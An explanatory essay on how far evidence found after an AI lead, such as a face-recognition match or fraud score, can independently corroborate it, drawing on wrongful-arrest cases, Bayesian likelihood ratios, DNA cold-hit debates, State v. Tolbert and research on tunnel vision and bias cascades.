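# Can evidence gathered after an AI-generated lead be independent?

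## What an AI lead is and what "independent" can mean

Police forces, tax offices and banks use AI systems to search collections of faces, files and transactions that are too large for people to go through, and to pick out a few for closer study. Each output is a lead, which investigators or auditors use to decide whom or what to examine. Nobody offers a lead as proof on its own, so proof has to come from follow-up evidence, which is whatever people gather about that person or item afterwards. The dispute is over how much this evidence can add, given that people looked for it because of the lead.

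In December 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, used a face search to look for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. The search led them to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Officers showed the restaurant's manager his photograph and five others, and she wrote that she was 100 percent sure he was the man. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Did the manager's answer support the search result, or did it repeat the same mistake?

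These details are one side's allegations, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, filed in Dillon's suit against the city and the officers. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful US arrests that followed a mistaken face match.

### How a face search produces a lead

The best-documented search led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed. His lawsuit made the records public, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to trace each step.

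A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. In the Williams case, investigators took three stills from a surveillance video. The stills had few pixels on the face and were rated as poor quality, but the search went ahead. Operators can also alter a probe image before submitting it. Clare Garvie's 2023 guide for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, lists edits from real investigations. One operator pasted another person's open eyes over a suspect's closed ones, and another replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet. The software cannot distinguish the original parts of such a picture from the added ones.

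The software then turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that encodes its features, and compares it with the template of every photograph in a database. The Michigan database held about 49 million driving-licence, identity-card and arrest photographs. Each comparison yields a score for how similar the two templates are. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, as the ACLU points out, because that chance also depends on whether the culprit is in the database. If he is not, every face the search returns is the wrong one, however high its score.

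The highest-scoring photographs form the candidate list. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that usually govern the list: the number of top matches to return and the minimum similarity score for inclusion. In the Williams case, two recognition engines, from Rank One Computing and NEC, each returned 243 candidates. A photograph from an expired licence of Williams's ranked ninth on the Rank One list, but NEC's list did not include him. His current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list.

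At most one person on a candidate list can be the culprit. The others are look-alikes, innocent people whom the search returns because they resemble the person sought, and a bigger database supplies closer ones. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this with police booking photographs in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They searched for eight men, excluding each man's own pictures, and recorded how similar the closest stranger was, on a scale where identical templates score 1. The average was 0.18 in a database of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. Police databases can be a thousand times larger than that.

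An analyst then chooses one face from the list, or none. The Michigan analyst reported several features shared by the probe image and Williams's photograph, but also noted that the probe was poor. People compare faces badly when an image is poor, and they do not seem to notice. In an experiment by Merino and colleagues, participants compared a sharp photograph with a degraded one. They were right 50.7% of the time when the degraded face had ten pixels between the pupils, which is what guessing would achieve, and 35.9% of the time when it had five. Their confidence was still 77% and 70.7%, respectively. Garvie adds that candidate photographs may arrive with arrest histories attached, so an officer can end up matching the crime to a criminal record instead of matching two faces.

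The last step is the report to the detective. The Michigan State Police print a warning in capitals at the top of theirs: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." Probable cause is the level of justified suspicion that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. The report can leave out much of what the analyst saw. In the Dillon case, the investigating officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features". According to the ACLU, the sergeant who ran the search did not tell him how many candidates it had returned, how the others had scored, or that the probe image was poor (it seems to have been a phone photograph of a computer screen). A detective who is given only a name and a high score has little means of judging either.

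Fraud and audit systems work in the same way. They score tax returns, invoices or card payments by how unusual each one is, or by how closely it resembles past fraud, and staff examine those with the highest scores. An honest business with odd accounts can look like a fraudulent one. The software may flag it, and the auditor may then suspect it because of the same oddities.

### Four meanings of "independent"

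Police rules often demand that something independent back up a lead. Detroit's policy, which the city rewrote when it settled with Williams, requires "additional independent reliable evidence" before an arrest, as the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) records. The word can mean at least four things there:

- **Origin:** investigators would have found the evidence without the lead.
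- **Errors:** whatever might make the evidence wrong is unrelated to whatever might make the lead wrong.
- **Judgement:** the person who assessed the evidence did not know about the lead.
- **Law:** a court treats the evidence as separate from the lead.

People mix up these senses, partly because they tend to occur together in ordinary police work. When a stranger walks into a station with a story that matches the file, the story is usually independent in all four senses. Evidence gathered after an AI lead can quite easily be independent in some senses but not others.

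Take origin first. In the Williams search the NEC engine ran regardless of what the Rank One engine returned, so a hit from NEC would have owed nothing to Rank One's. It would still have been weak support, because both engines worked from the same poor stills and the same database, and a face close enough to mislead one might well mislead the other. That is a shared error: a single cause, here facial resemblance in a bad picture, that can make the lead and the later evidence wrong together. (As it turned out NEC's list left Williams out, which was a reason for doubt.)

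Dillon's case is the reverse. In January 2024 the investigating officer asked for licence-plate reader data on Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days on either side. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. Nobody would have looked up those plates without the face match, so the check was not at all independent in origin. But its errors don't depend on anyone's looks. A man's resemblance to a stranger doesn't make a reader more likely to miss his plate, or make him more likely to travel in somebody else's car. The plate check was therefore a real test of the lead, even though the lead prompted it. According to the ACLU, the officer left the result out of his warrant application.

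Hiding the lead from the person who judges the evidence stops the lead from influencing them, but the resemblance that misled the algorithm can still mislead them too. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Some pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as a match. The volunteers were told nothing about the algorithms' decisions, yet they accepted 8.5% of the weaker false matches as the same person, and 21% of the strongest. The weaker pairs would pass only at settings with a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, while the strongest would pass at settings with a rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The volunteers' judgement was independent in the sense that they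 did not know what the algorithm had concluded, but they still made more mistakes on the faces it had scored as most alike.

The legal sense of "independent" is a separate one. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Judges and police rules differ on what counts as corroboration. A Florida judge signed the warrant for Dillon on an application that cited both the face match and the manager's choice of photograph in a lineup. Detroit's policy would not have let police request a warrant on that basis, because it does not accept a lineup as the independent evidence that a face match needs. Whether a rule accepts the manager's choice as corroboration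 does not change how likely that choice was to be wrong.

### How much the later evidence adds

The sense about errors bears most directly of the four on how much evidence should change anyone's opinion, and it has an exact definition in probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that the person named is the culprit, E1 the lead and E2 the follow-up evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing evidence E if H is true.

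The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it turns up equally often whether or not H is true. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds on H after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

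When a lead has come first, the calculation has to take account of it. The odds after the lead are the new starting point, and the multiplier for the second item is

P(E2 | H, E1) / P(E2 | not H, E1)

The top line is how often the follow-up evidence would appear among guilty people whom the lead has picked out, and the bottom line is how often it would appear among innocent people whom the lead has picked out. Because the lead selected these innocent people, they are not a random sample of the innocent population. The lead may even have selected them for the same feature that the second test responds to.

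Sometimes the selection makes no difference. E1 and E2 are conditionally independent if, once we fix whether H is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. E1 then drops out of both lines, and E2 keeps the weight it would have had alone. The definition has to fix whether H is true because two good sources tracking the same fact should often agree. Conditional independence requires only that they have no *further* reason to agree.

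Suppose a lead has a 20% chance of being right, so that of 100 people named by such leads, 20 are guilty and 80 are innocent. A second test is positive for 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. If the test is conditionally independent of the lead, it is positive for 16 of the guilty and 4 of the innocent. Sixteen of the 20 people who test positive are guilty, so a positive result raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 80%.

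Now suppose that the innocent people this lead picks out are unusual, and 40% of them would test positive. The test still catches 16 of the guilty, but it also flags 32 innocent people, so 33% of the 48 people who test positive are guilty. The detective sees the same positive result in both cases. The test's manual also lists the same 5% error rate, because whoever measured it tried the test on ordinary innocent people.

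| | Test independent of the lead | Test shares the lead's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who test positive | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Innocent people who test positive | 4 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 16 | 2 |
| Chance of guilt after a positive result | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of guilt after a negative result | 5% | 8% |

Selection by a face search probably also makes a later test that relies on looks more likely to catch a guilty person, because a culprit found by the search has, almost by definition, a photograph that looks like the probe image. But that rate can rise only from 80% to 100%, and at 100% the chance of guilt after a positive result reaches 38%. Selection weakens the evidence because the rate of positive results among innocent people has much further to rise.

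In the last row of the table, a negative result keeps most of its force even when the test shares the lead's errors, because disagreement is more informative when it comes from a test that tends to agree with the lead. With these figures, shared error weakens evidence for a lead far more than it weakens evidence against it.

The 40% is invented for the example, but the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues gives some idea of real values. Their volunteers correctly accepted 67% of the pairs that showed one person. They also wrongly accepted 8.5% of the weaker false matches and 21% of the strongest. A verdict of "same person" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8 against the weaker false matches and about 3 against the strongest. If a lead has a 20% chance of being right, that verdict would raise the chance to 66% in the first case and 44% in the second. These figures apply to untrained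 people looking at clean, front-facing photographs from a pool of about 2,000 people. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on the closer look-alikes that a larger database would supply.

The formula also shows how the other senses of "independent" bear on the weight of evidence. What the person judging the evidence knows can matter a good deal. An examiner who has heard about the match may see a likeness he would otherwise have missed, which raises the formula's denominator separately from any effect of resemblance. Blind verification, a second examination by someone who does not know the first result, removes the effect of that knowledge but not the effect of resemblance. The formula has no separate term for the evidence's origin. Whether investigators would have found the evidence anyway affects its weight only if the way they found it changes how often an innocent person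 would produce it, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

There are three positions in that disagreement. The first is that how investigators came to look has no bearing on what they found, so a bank record or a fingerprint proves as much after an AI lead as it would have without one. The second is that the lead contaminates the evidence gathered afterward, because it has already singled out a person and influenced what people look for and how they interpret it. The third is that independence is a matter of degree, and investigators have to secure it by procedure.

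## The view that how evidence was found does not weaken it

Police in Middleburg Heights, a suburb in Ohio, wanted to identify a man who had stolen headsets from a shop. They ran images from the shop's cameras through Clearview AI, a search engine that indexes billions of pictures from social media and mugshot websites, and compared the results with a driving-licence photograph. Two weeks later, they say, the man came back to the same shop in the same clothes, and they arrested him. The police chief, Robert Swanson, told News 5 Cleveland that a face search is "not evidence" and is "just to give us direction."

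Swanson's remark is close to the view that the origin of evidence does not matter. A lead gives investigators a place to look, and the strength of what they find there depends on how often it would turn up against an innocent person. An innocent man who happens to resemble a thief has no particular reason to visit the same shop as the thief in the same clothes, and that would be just as true if his name had come from a neighbour or a lucky guess. On this view, a bad lead wastes time but does little other harm, because investigators usually won't find follow-up evidence against an innocent person.

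### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long drawn a similar distinction. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how someone came to think of an idea, from the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments that would have come out the same way however he had thought of it, and they don't count the daydream for or against it.

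Statisticians have a more exact version of this view, the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a hypothesis only through their likelihood ratio. Suppose a woman wonders whether a coin favours heads, tosses it, and gets nine heads and three tails. She may have planned to toss it 12 times, or to keep going until the third tail. This exact result is a quarter as probable under the second plan as under the first, whether the coin is fair or biased, so the factor cancels out of every likelihood ratio. Under the likelihood principle, her plan is therefore irrelevant to whether the coin favours heads.

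Many statisticians disagree. A standard significance test measures how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as hers, which is 7.3% of the time under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. The figures differ because the test also counts results that could have happened but didn't, and the plan determines which results those are. People who use such tests think these other results matter because they show how often a method of investigation will mislead those who rely on it. The same disagreement underlies a long-running debate about evidence found by searching.

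### The dispute over DNA databases

When police have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, they can compare it with every profile in a database. A match found this way is often called a cold hit. Is it weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected?

Two committees of the US National Research Council thought that a match found by searching a DNA database needed special treatment. In 1992 the first committee advised laboratories to test a suspect found this way on further genetic markers, and to count only those new markers in the statistics given to the court. In 1996 the second let them count all the markers, but told them to multiply the match probability (the chance that a random, unrelated person would have the same profile) by the number of profiles in the database. The reasoning was that each extra comparison is another opportunity for a coincidental match.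 *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) gives the example of a database with 14 million profiles, where the 1996 correction makes a match 14 million times weaker as evidence.

In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended a correction of this kind by deriving it from a likelihood ratio. But David Balding and Peter Donnelly had already argued that the search does not weaken the match and, if anything, slightly strengthens it, because it also rules out everyone else in the database. Philip Dawid took their side in reply to Stockmarr.

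An example shows how both calculations are correct. Suppose that the DNA came from one of 10 million people, each equally likely to be the source, and that 1 million of them are in the database. The match probability is 1 in 100 million, and the search returns exactly one man.

Balding and Donnelly worked out the odds that one particular man left the DNA, while Stockmarr worked out the odds that somebody in the database did. The two claims were very different before the search, but became equivalent once it had cleared everyone else in the database.

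| | "This man left the DNA" | "Someone in the database left the DNA" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of the single match | about 111 million | 100 |
| Odds after the search | about 11 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |

Either way the man is about 92% likely to be the source. The only other possible sources are the 9 million people outside the database, and on average 0.09 of them would share the profile. If police had instead picked one man at random from the 10 million, tested nobody else and found a match, the figure would be 91%, because slightly more people would remain untested.

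Mixing numbers from the two columns leads to errors. If a court combines Stockmarr's likelihood ratio of 100 with the starting odds for one particular man, it gets odds of 1 to 100,000 and will release somebody who is probably the source. The opposite mistake is to rely on the 111 million and forget that the man started at 1 in 10 million. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, recall a similar mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). A couple stood trial because they fitted witnesses' descriptions, and prosecutors told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would fit. The jury convicted, and a higher court overturned the verdict because of the faulty statistics. The committee's correction protects against that kind of error, but it does so by changing the question being asked.

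Slooten and Meester also explain why the argument has lasted. In court, the expert is supposed to supply the likelihood ratio, while the judge and jury supply the starting odds. But after a search, the likelihood ratio for one particular man depends on how likely the source was to be in the database, which is a matter for the court. In the example, the ratio is 111 million instead of 100 million because 1 million of the 10 million possible sources were in the database. Mathematicians can simply report the final probability, which is the same for every reasonable choice of hypotheses, but an expert witness often can't.

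They also have a result that goes against most people's intuition. Imagine an island where one inhabitant has committed a crime, and the culprit is known to have some rare trait. If police test one islander at random and he has the trait, the chance that he is guilty is

1 / (1 + Np)

where N is the number of other islanders and p is how common the trait is. Np is therefore the number of innocent people expected to have it. If police instead test one islander after another until they find somebody with the trait, the chance of guilt is the average value of 1/U, where U is the number of islanders who have it, the culprit included. On a large island where Np is 1, the two formulas give 50% and 63%. A suspect whom police found by searching is *more* likely to be guilty. The reason is that when a random person turns out to have the trait, the trait is probably commoner on the island than anyone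 had supposed. A search that was always going to stop at somebody with the trait gives no such hint.

Cold hits probably feel weak because an ordinary suspect comes with other evidence. Police had some reason to test him, such as a motive or a witness, and that reason raises the starting odds that he is guilty. A suspect found through a cold hit has nothing against him except the match, so the case against him is weaker overall, even though the match adds as much to it as it would to any other case.

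The 1992 advice discards good information, since the markers used in the search are evidence too. But it relies on a real property of DNA. Laboratories choose markers that people inherit more or less separately, so a stranger who matches on the first set by coincidence is no more likely than anyone else to match on the second. Selecting a man through the search therefore doesn't change the second test's error rate.

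### From a candidate list to a likely culprit

Face searches produce many coincidental matches, while DNA searches produce very few. If face-matching software wrongly matches 1 stranger in 100,000, a search of 5 million photographs, each of a different person, will return about 50 look-alikes. Suppose the culprit has an even chance of being in the database, and the search will find him if he is. Then each person on the candidate list has about a 1% chance of being the culprit, which is half of one-fiftieth.

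A 1% chance of guilt is too low to justify an arrest. Suppose police then find a second item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, such as a payment record that would always exist for the culprit but for only one in 1,000 innocent candidates. This changes the odds of guilt from 1:99 to about 10:1, which raises the chance of guilt from 1% to about 91%.

If police ran 1,000 searches like this one and checked everyone on every list, the check would identify the culprit in the 500 searches whose lists included him. It would also wrongly implicate 50 of the about 50,000 innocent people on the lists. Of the 550 people implicated, 500 (91%) would be guilty.

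The lead is poor, but the conclusion is still fairly strong, and checking 50 people does not weaken it. If police check the whole list and the record turns up for only one person, the chance that he is the culprit is about 95%, because the other candidates have been ruled out. Balding and Donnelly found the same effect in DNA searches.

The lead is useful here because it reduces 5 million people to 50. The same payment record would fit about 5,000 innocent people in the whole database, so it would be nearly worthless on its own. The strength of the detective's case depends on how long the list is and how good the second piece of evidence is. News 5 Cleveland reported that one search in Middleburg Heights gave 284 leads. Before any other evidence, the average probability of guilt for people on a list that long can't be much more than a third of 1%. For someone starting at that average, the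 later evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 300 to make guilt more likely than not.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how badly intuition can go wrong about systems that search for suspicious patterns instead of faces. He imagines software that monitors 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them, and the software flags anybody who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is about 1 in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 with 33 zeros). But the software accepts *any* 15 of the 1,000, so it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

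Pollanen thinks this settles the DNA dispute. A bigger database hardly weakens a match when coincidental matches are rare, as in DNA searches, but when they are common, a true match is hard to pick out among them. That is a useful warning about leads, but it doesn't count against Balding and Donnelly, whose method covers both situations. With 50 look-alikes on the list, it correctly gives each candidate a low probability, so the case against any one of them has to rest mostly on later evidence.

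His example does show that follow-up evidence has to be new. An investigator who opens a flagged person's file will find 15 suspicious matches. They may look damning, but the software flagged him because of them, so the calculation already includes them.

### State v. Tolbert

A Cleveland murder case shows what a later fact can and can't add to a face match. Calabrese (2025) recounts the case in *State v. Tolbert*, an opinion for an Ohio appeal court.

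On 14 February 2024 a man shot Blake Story twice on a Cleveland street, and paramedics found Story dead in his bathtub the next day. City cameras had recorded the shooting. The gunman, in a dark Adidas tracksuit, appeared near 403 East 152nd Street, turned into its driveway so that Story would pass him, then followed and shot him. Minutes later he came back in different trousers, seemed to look for something on the ground, and ran towards number 403. Detectives began to watch the area through live cameras.

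On 20 February police saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of number 403 and go to a shop. They collected the shop's video and sent stills from it to a fusion center, a regional office that shares intelligence among police forces. The center used Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert as a "likely match". According to the ACLU, the search returned at least eight photographs of several people. Detective Michael Legg then swore that Tolbert was on parole to 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1, which was the address police were already watching.

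If the parole record did give that address, it was strong support for the match. Suppose the building houses 36 of Cleveland's roughly 360,000 residents. An innocent look-alike from the city would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of living there, and one from elsewhere would have a smaller chance. As with the plate-reader check in Dillon's case, it doesn't matter that police looked only because of the lead. But this reasoning holds only if nobody used the address to choose Tolbert from the list and the look-alike isn't a relative, since brothers often look alike and live together.

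However, the address supports only the claim that the man in the shop video was Tolbert, not that he was the killer. Detectives had followed that man to the shop because he came from the area of number 403, so it is hardly surprising that he lived there. The link between him and the gunman rested on build, hair, clothes and walk, seen on videos recorded six days apart, and even a perfect face match would not have strengthened it.

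A judge signed a search warrant the same day. On 21 February officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol, a black Adidas tracksuit and Tolbert. These finds bear on the killing in a way that the address does not. Calabrese's opinion contains no test showing that the pistol fired the fatal bullets, but such a test would be powerful evidence however the police came to search the apartment.

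The defence asked the trial court to exclude everything from the search. Legg's warrant application had referred only to "an identification" received through the fusion center. He had not mentioned face recognition or the disclaimer on its results, which described them as leads and barred their use in court filings. The defence also argued that the report from the state's law-enforcement database did not show Apartment 1 as Tolbert's parole address, and that on the night of the shooting the cameras showed the suspect going in and out of number 363, not number 403.

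If the defence is right about the record, the match loses the best support it had at the time of the warrant. Officers found Tolbert in the apartment the next day, which is good evidence that he was the man in the shop video, but a warrant has to be based on what police knew when they applied for it.

In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use it at trial. He compared the face match to a tip from an anonymous informant and called the mention of parole "a little poison". Prosecutors said they could not get a conviction without the evidence, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

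On 25 September 2025 the appeal court reversed that order and sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, whether the rest of the application would have justified the search, or whether Legg had presented a significant inference as fact. The appeal court did not hold that the evidence was admissible.

By 27 April 2026 the state was again appealing against a suppression order. That day, the ACLU and three other organisations filed a brief supporting Tolbert. They argued that without the supposed identification, nothing in the application tied the suspect to one apartment in a three-storey building. The state replied that the door the suspect used leads only to Apartment 1. The ACLU answered that Legg had left that out of his application.

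Courts suppress evidence because of how police obtained it, and suppressing it doesn't change how strong it is. This litigation over the pistol and the tracksuit is therefore not about whether they are weak evidence. Someone who thinks that how evidence was found doesn't affect its strength can still support suppression as a way to make detectives tell judges the truth.

In a 2024 order that the ACLU attached to its brief, a Minnesota court did not count the failings of a face search against an independent tip. Police investigating a burglary had run the search, which returned 20 booking photographs, and an analyst chose Gerald Archambault's. Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face-search evidence as unreliable but refused to dismiss the charge, because the tip had also named Archambault.

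### A lead that nobody needs to trust

The view is most convincing when a check is so exact that the quality of the lead doesn't matter. An example comes from cryptography. ECDSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of these curves in 2000. Each of the curves in question came with a "seed", a long number that helps determine the curve. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

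Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best previous story of where the curves came from. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, supposedly typed a joke sentence about himself and a colleague getting a raise, then turned it into a seed with a hash function, which converts any text into a number of fixed length. Amateurs investigated, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, but nobody found the sentence.

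In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the AI model Claude, without mentioning the story about the sentence. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock.

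Valsorda wrote his own program to test this, which he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The generator produces candidate seeds one after another, and the program rejects each candidate that doesn't give a valid curve. When the generator starts from 14:50:08 on 30 August 1997, the 2,688th candidate is the published seed of the curve P-384. Other times in 1997 and 1998 give the seeds of the other curves he checked.

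This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10^48 possible seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and the program never needed more than about 7,000 candidates from any one second, so a search of this kind could reach roughly 400 billion seeds. The chance that a seed of some other origin would be among them is less than 1 in 10^36, yet the method reproduces several published seeds.

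Valsorda didn't need to know how Claude reached its answer, or how often it is wrong about such things, because a wrong answer would have made his program print the wrong numbers. The story about the joke sentence was a bad lead for years, but it never produced a false confirmation, because no sentence people tried hashed to the right seed. The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were left out, so the check confirmed where the published seeds came from but not how they were chosen from the valid ones.

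### What the argument assumes

Police evidence is rarely like this. The calculation that raised a candidate's probability from 1% to 91% depended on the likelihood ratio staying at 1,000 for people picked out by a face search. The likelihood principle doesn't guarantee that, because look-alikes are not a random sample of the public.

Suppose the second item would turn up for 1 in 10 innocent look-alikes instead of 1 in 1,000. It would then raise the chance of guilt from 1% to only about 9%. Guilt becomes more likely than not only if the item would turn up for fewer than about 1 in 100 innocent look-alikes.

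Slooten and Meester include this problem in the mathematics of the island. In their basic formula, whether one islander has the trait is unrelated to whether another does. They then allow the trait to be correlated, so that people who resemble the culprit in some way are more likely to share it. The calculation must then use the probability that the suspect would have the trait if somebody else were the culprit, rather than the trait's general frequency. They also allow for a biased search, where the choice of suspect depends on who the culprit is. A face search is biased in this sense, since an innocent man is more likely to come up if the real culprit looks like him.

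They treat these two complications separately, and find that many biased searches are mathematically equivalent to an unbiased search for a correlated trait. This makes it harder to draw a sharp line between how investigators found a suspect and what the evidence against him shows. In those cases, the same loss of weight can be attributed to either one, depending on how somebody sets up the problem.

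The assumption is safe for some kinds of evidence but not others. A payment record's error rate should stay the same when the lead came from a face search, but the error rate of a witness's comparison of faces may not. The lead can also change the error rate after the search, if an examiner who knows about the lead reads an unclear result as a match, or if investigators collect only evidence that fits it.

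## The view that a lead contaminates the evidence that follows

Many of the psychologists and lawyers who study wrongful convictions think nobody should take evidence gathered after a lead at face value. In their view, a lead directs people to existing evidence but also changes what witnesses remember, what examiners see and what police write down, so the lead itself creates some of the evidence that seems to confirm it.

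The problem is older than AI. *Pathways to Suspicion* (Lowrey-Kinberg, Senn et al., 2018) describes a man it calls Marcus Cardin, whose car police stopped while a friend was driving it. Several weeks earlier, two men had raped a woman in a car park, and she had said that one of them had short cropped hair and a single stud earring, as Cardin did. Because the officer suspected him, Cardin's picture was put in a photo array. The woman chose it, and he spent more than a decade in prison, even though the other attacker swore that Cardin had nothing to do with the crime. DNA eventually identified the man Cardin had been mistaken for, who had his right ear pierced, whereas Cardin had his left.

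Lowrey-Kinberg and colleagues also examined how 444 innocent men first became suspects in violent crimes. In 22% of the cases a victim or witness named the wrong man by mistake, in 19% somebody lied, and in 10% an officer thought the man fitted a description. The suspicion began with physical evidence in only 7%. They regard the initial suspicion, whatever its source, as the first step toward tunnel vision.

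### Tunnel vision

Tunnel vision occurs when police focus on one suspect and neglect other possibilities and evidence that points away from him. *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006) reviewed what had gone wrong in more than 170 US cases where DNA had cleared a convicted person. The cases involved mistaken witnesses, false confessions, bad forensic work, lying informants and poor defence lawyers. Findley and Scott argued that tunnel vision was present in almost all of the cases and contributed to each of the other problems.

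Some of the contamination comes from ordinary psychology. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, affects which questions a detective asks and how he interprets the answers. Hindsight bias then makes the early clues seem to have pointed to the suspect all along.

Institutions add to tunnel vision. Victims, newspapers and senior officers want an arrest. Police choose what to pass on to prosecutors, who seldom find out afterwards if they convicted the wrong person. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision*, prosecutors are also at risk when they work closely with the police team or have a weak circumstantial case. Findley and Scott add that the justice system sometimes teaches tunnel vision on purpose, for example by training police to assume a suspect is guilty when they question him.

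Warnings may not do much to prevent tunnel vision. The Canadian service's *Understanding Tunnel Vision* describes it as a set of mental processes that everyone has, and says that education and conscious effort can't prevent it on their own. If that is right, a detective who reads the capitalized warning at the top of a Michigan face-search report may still believe the match, even though the warning may keep him from making an arrest on that basis alone.

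### How one mistake spreads

A justice system has several stages partly so that each can catch the mistakes of the one before. Suppose three checks each miss one mistake in ten. If they fail independently, only one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three. If a shared cause makes them all miss the same mistakes, one in ten does. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, makes this point with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each check is a slice and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. He thinks the holes often line up in criminal justice because police, forensic examiners and prosecutors talk to one another.

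Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic experts, describes two ways a lead can contaminate later evidence. In the first, a bias cascade, one piece of information passes from stage to stage and influences people at each. For example, a crime-scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record, which affects what she collects. She then mentions the record to the fingerprint examiner, although it has no bearing on the examiner's work. Dror cites research which found that more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examinations included the suspect's criminal history.

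In a bias snowball, each person influenced by earlier findings adds a new one that influences the next person. Suppose an eyewitness picks out a suspect. A DNA examiner hears about this while studying a mixture of several people's DNA, which takes considerable judgement to interpret, and concludes that the suspect contributed to it. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA. She has more reason to expect a match than the DNA examiner had, even though both findings may stem from one witness's mistake. Prosecutors can add to the bias by asking an examiner to reconsider a result or reword a report.

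A face match could start either process. It starts a cascade if a detective tells both a witness and a fingerprint examiner that the software has found the man, and a snowball if he also tells the examiner that the witness agreed. Dror mainly describes mechanisms and gives examples. As he says, researchers have mostly studied one stage at a time, so they know more about the separate links than about how often a whole chain forms.

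### What a confession does to other evidence

The best-known research on how one kind of evidence can change another concerns confessions. Many US states require some corroboration before a confession can support a conviction, and courts generally presume that a confession and an eyewitness are separate sources. The psychologist Saul Kassin and his colleagues have spent years testing that presumption.

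In 2009 Lisa Hasel and Kassin staged a theft in front of 206 people, then asked each of them to pick the thief from a photo lineup. The thief wasn't in it, so anyone they picked was innocent. Two days later the researchers told some witnesses that the man they had picked had confessed, others that he had denied it, and others that a different man in the lineup had confessed. Of those told that a different man had confessed, 61% changed their identification. Of the witnesses who had correctly picked nobody, half chose a man after the researchers told them he had confessed.

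No real thief had confessed, and the witnesses learned nothing new about the face they had seen. But a detective who saw only their second answers would have had a confession and several witnesses who agreed with it. The experiment also shows how evidence in a suspect's favour can disappear. A witness who says "he isn't there" helps an innocent man, but half of the witnesses who had said this stopped saying it.

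In 2012, Kassin, Daniel Bogart and Jacqueline Kerner looked for the same thing in real cases. They used the Innocence Project's files on people cleared by DNA to compare cases with a false confession to cases with a mistaken eyewitness. Of the false-confession cases, 78% contained at least one other piece of bad evidence: faulty forensic science in 63%, a mistaken eyewitness in 29% and an informant in 19%. Multiple errors were significantly more common in these cases than in the eyewitness cases. When a false-confession case had multiple errors, the confession had usually come first.

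We would expect that order if confessions corrupt later evidence, but the files can't prove that they do. Police who are sure a man is guilty may press him for a confession and the laboratory for a match, and their certainty would then explain both errors.

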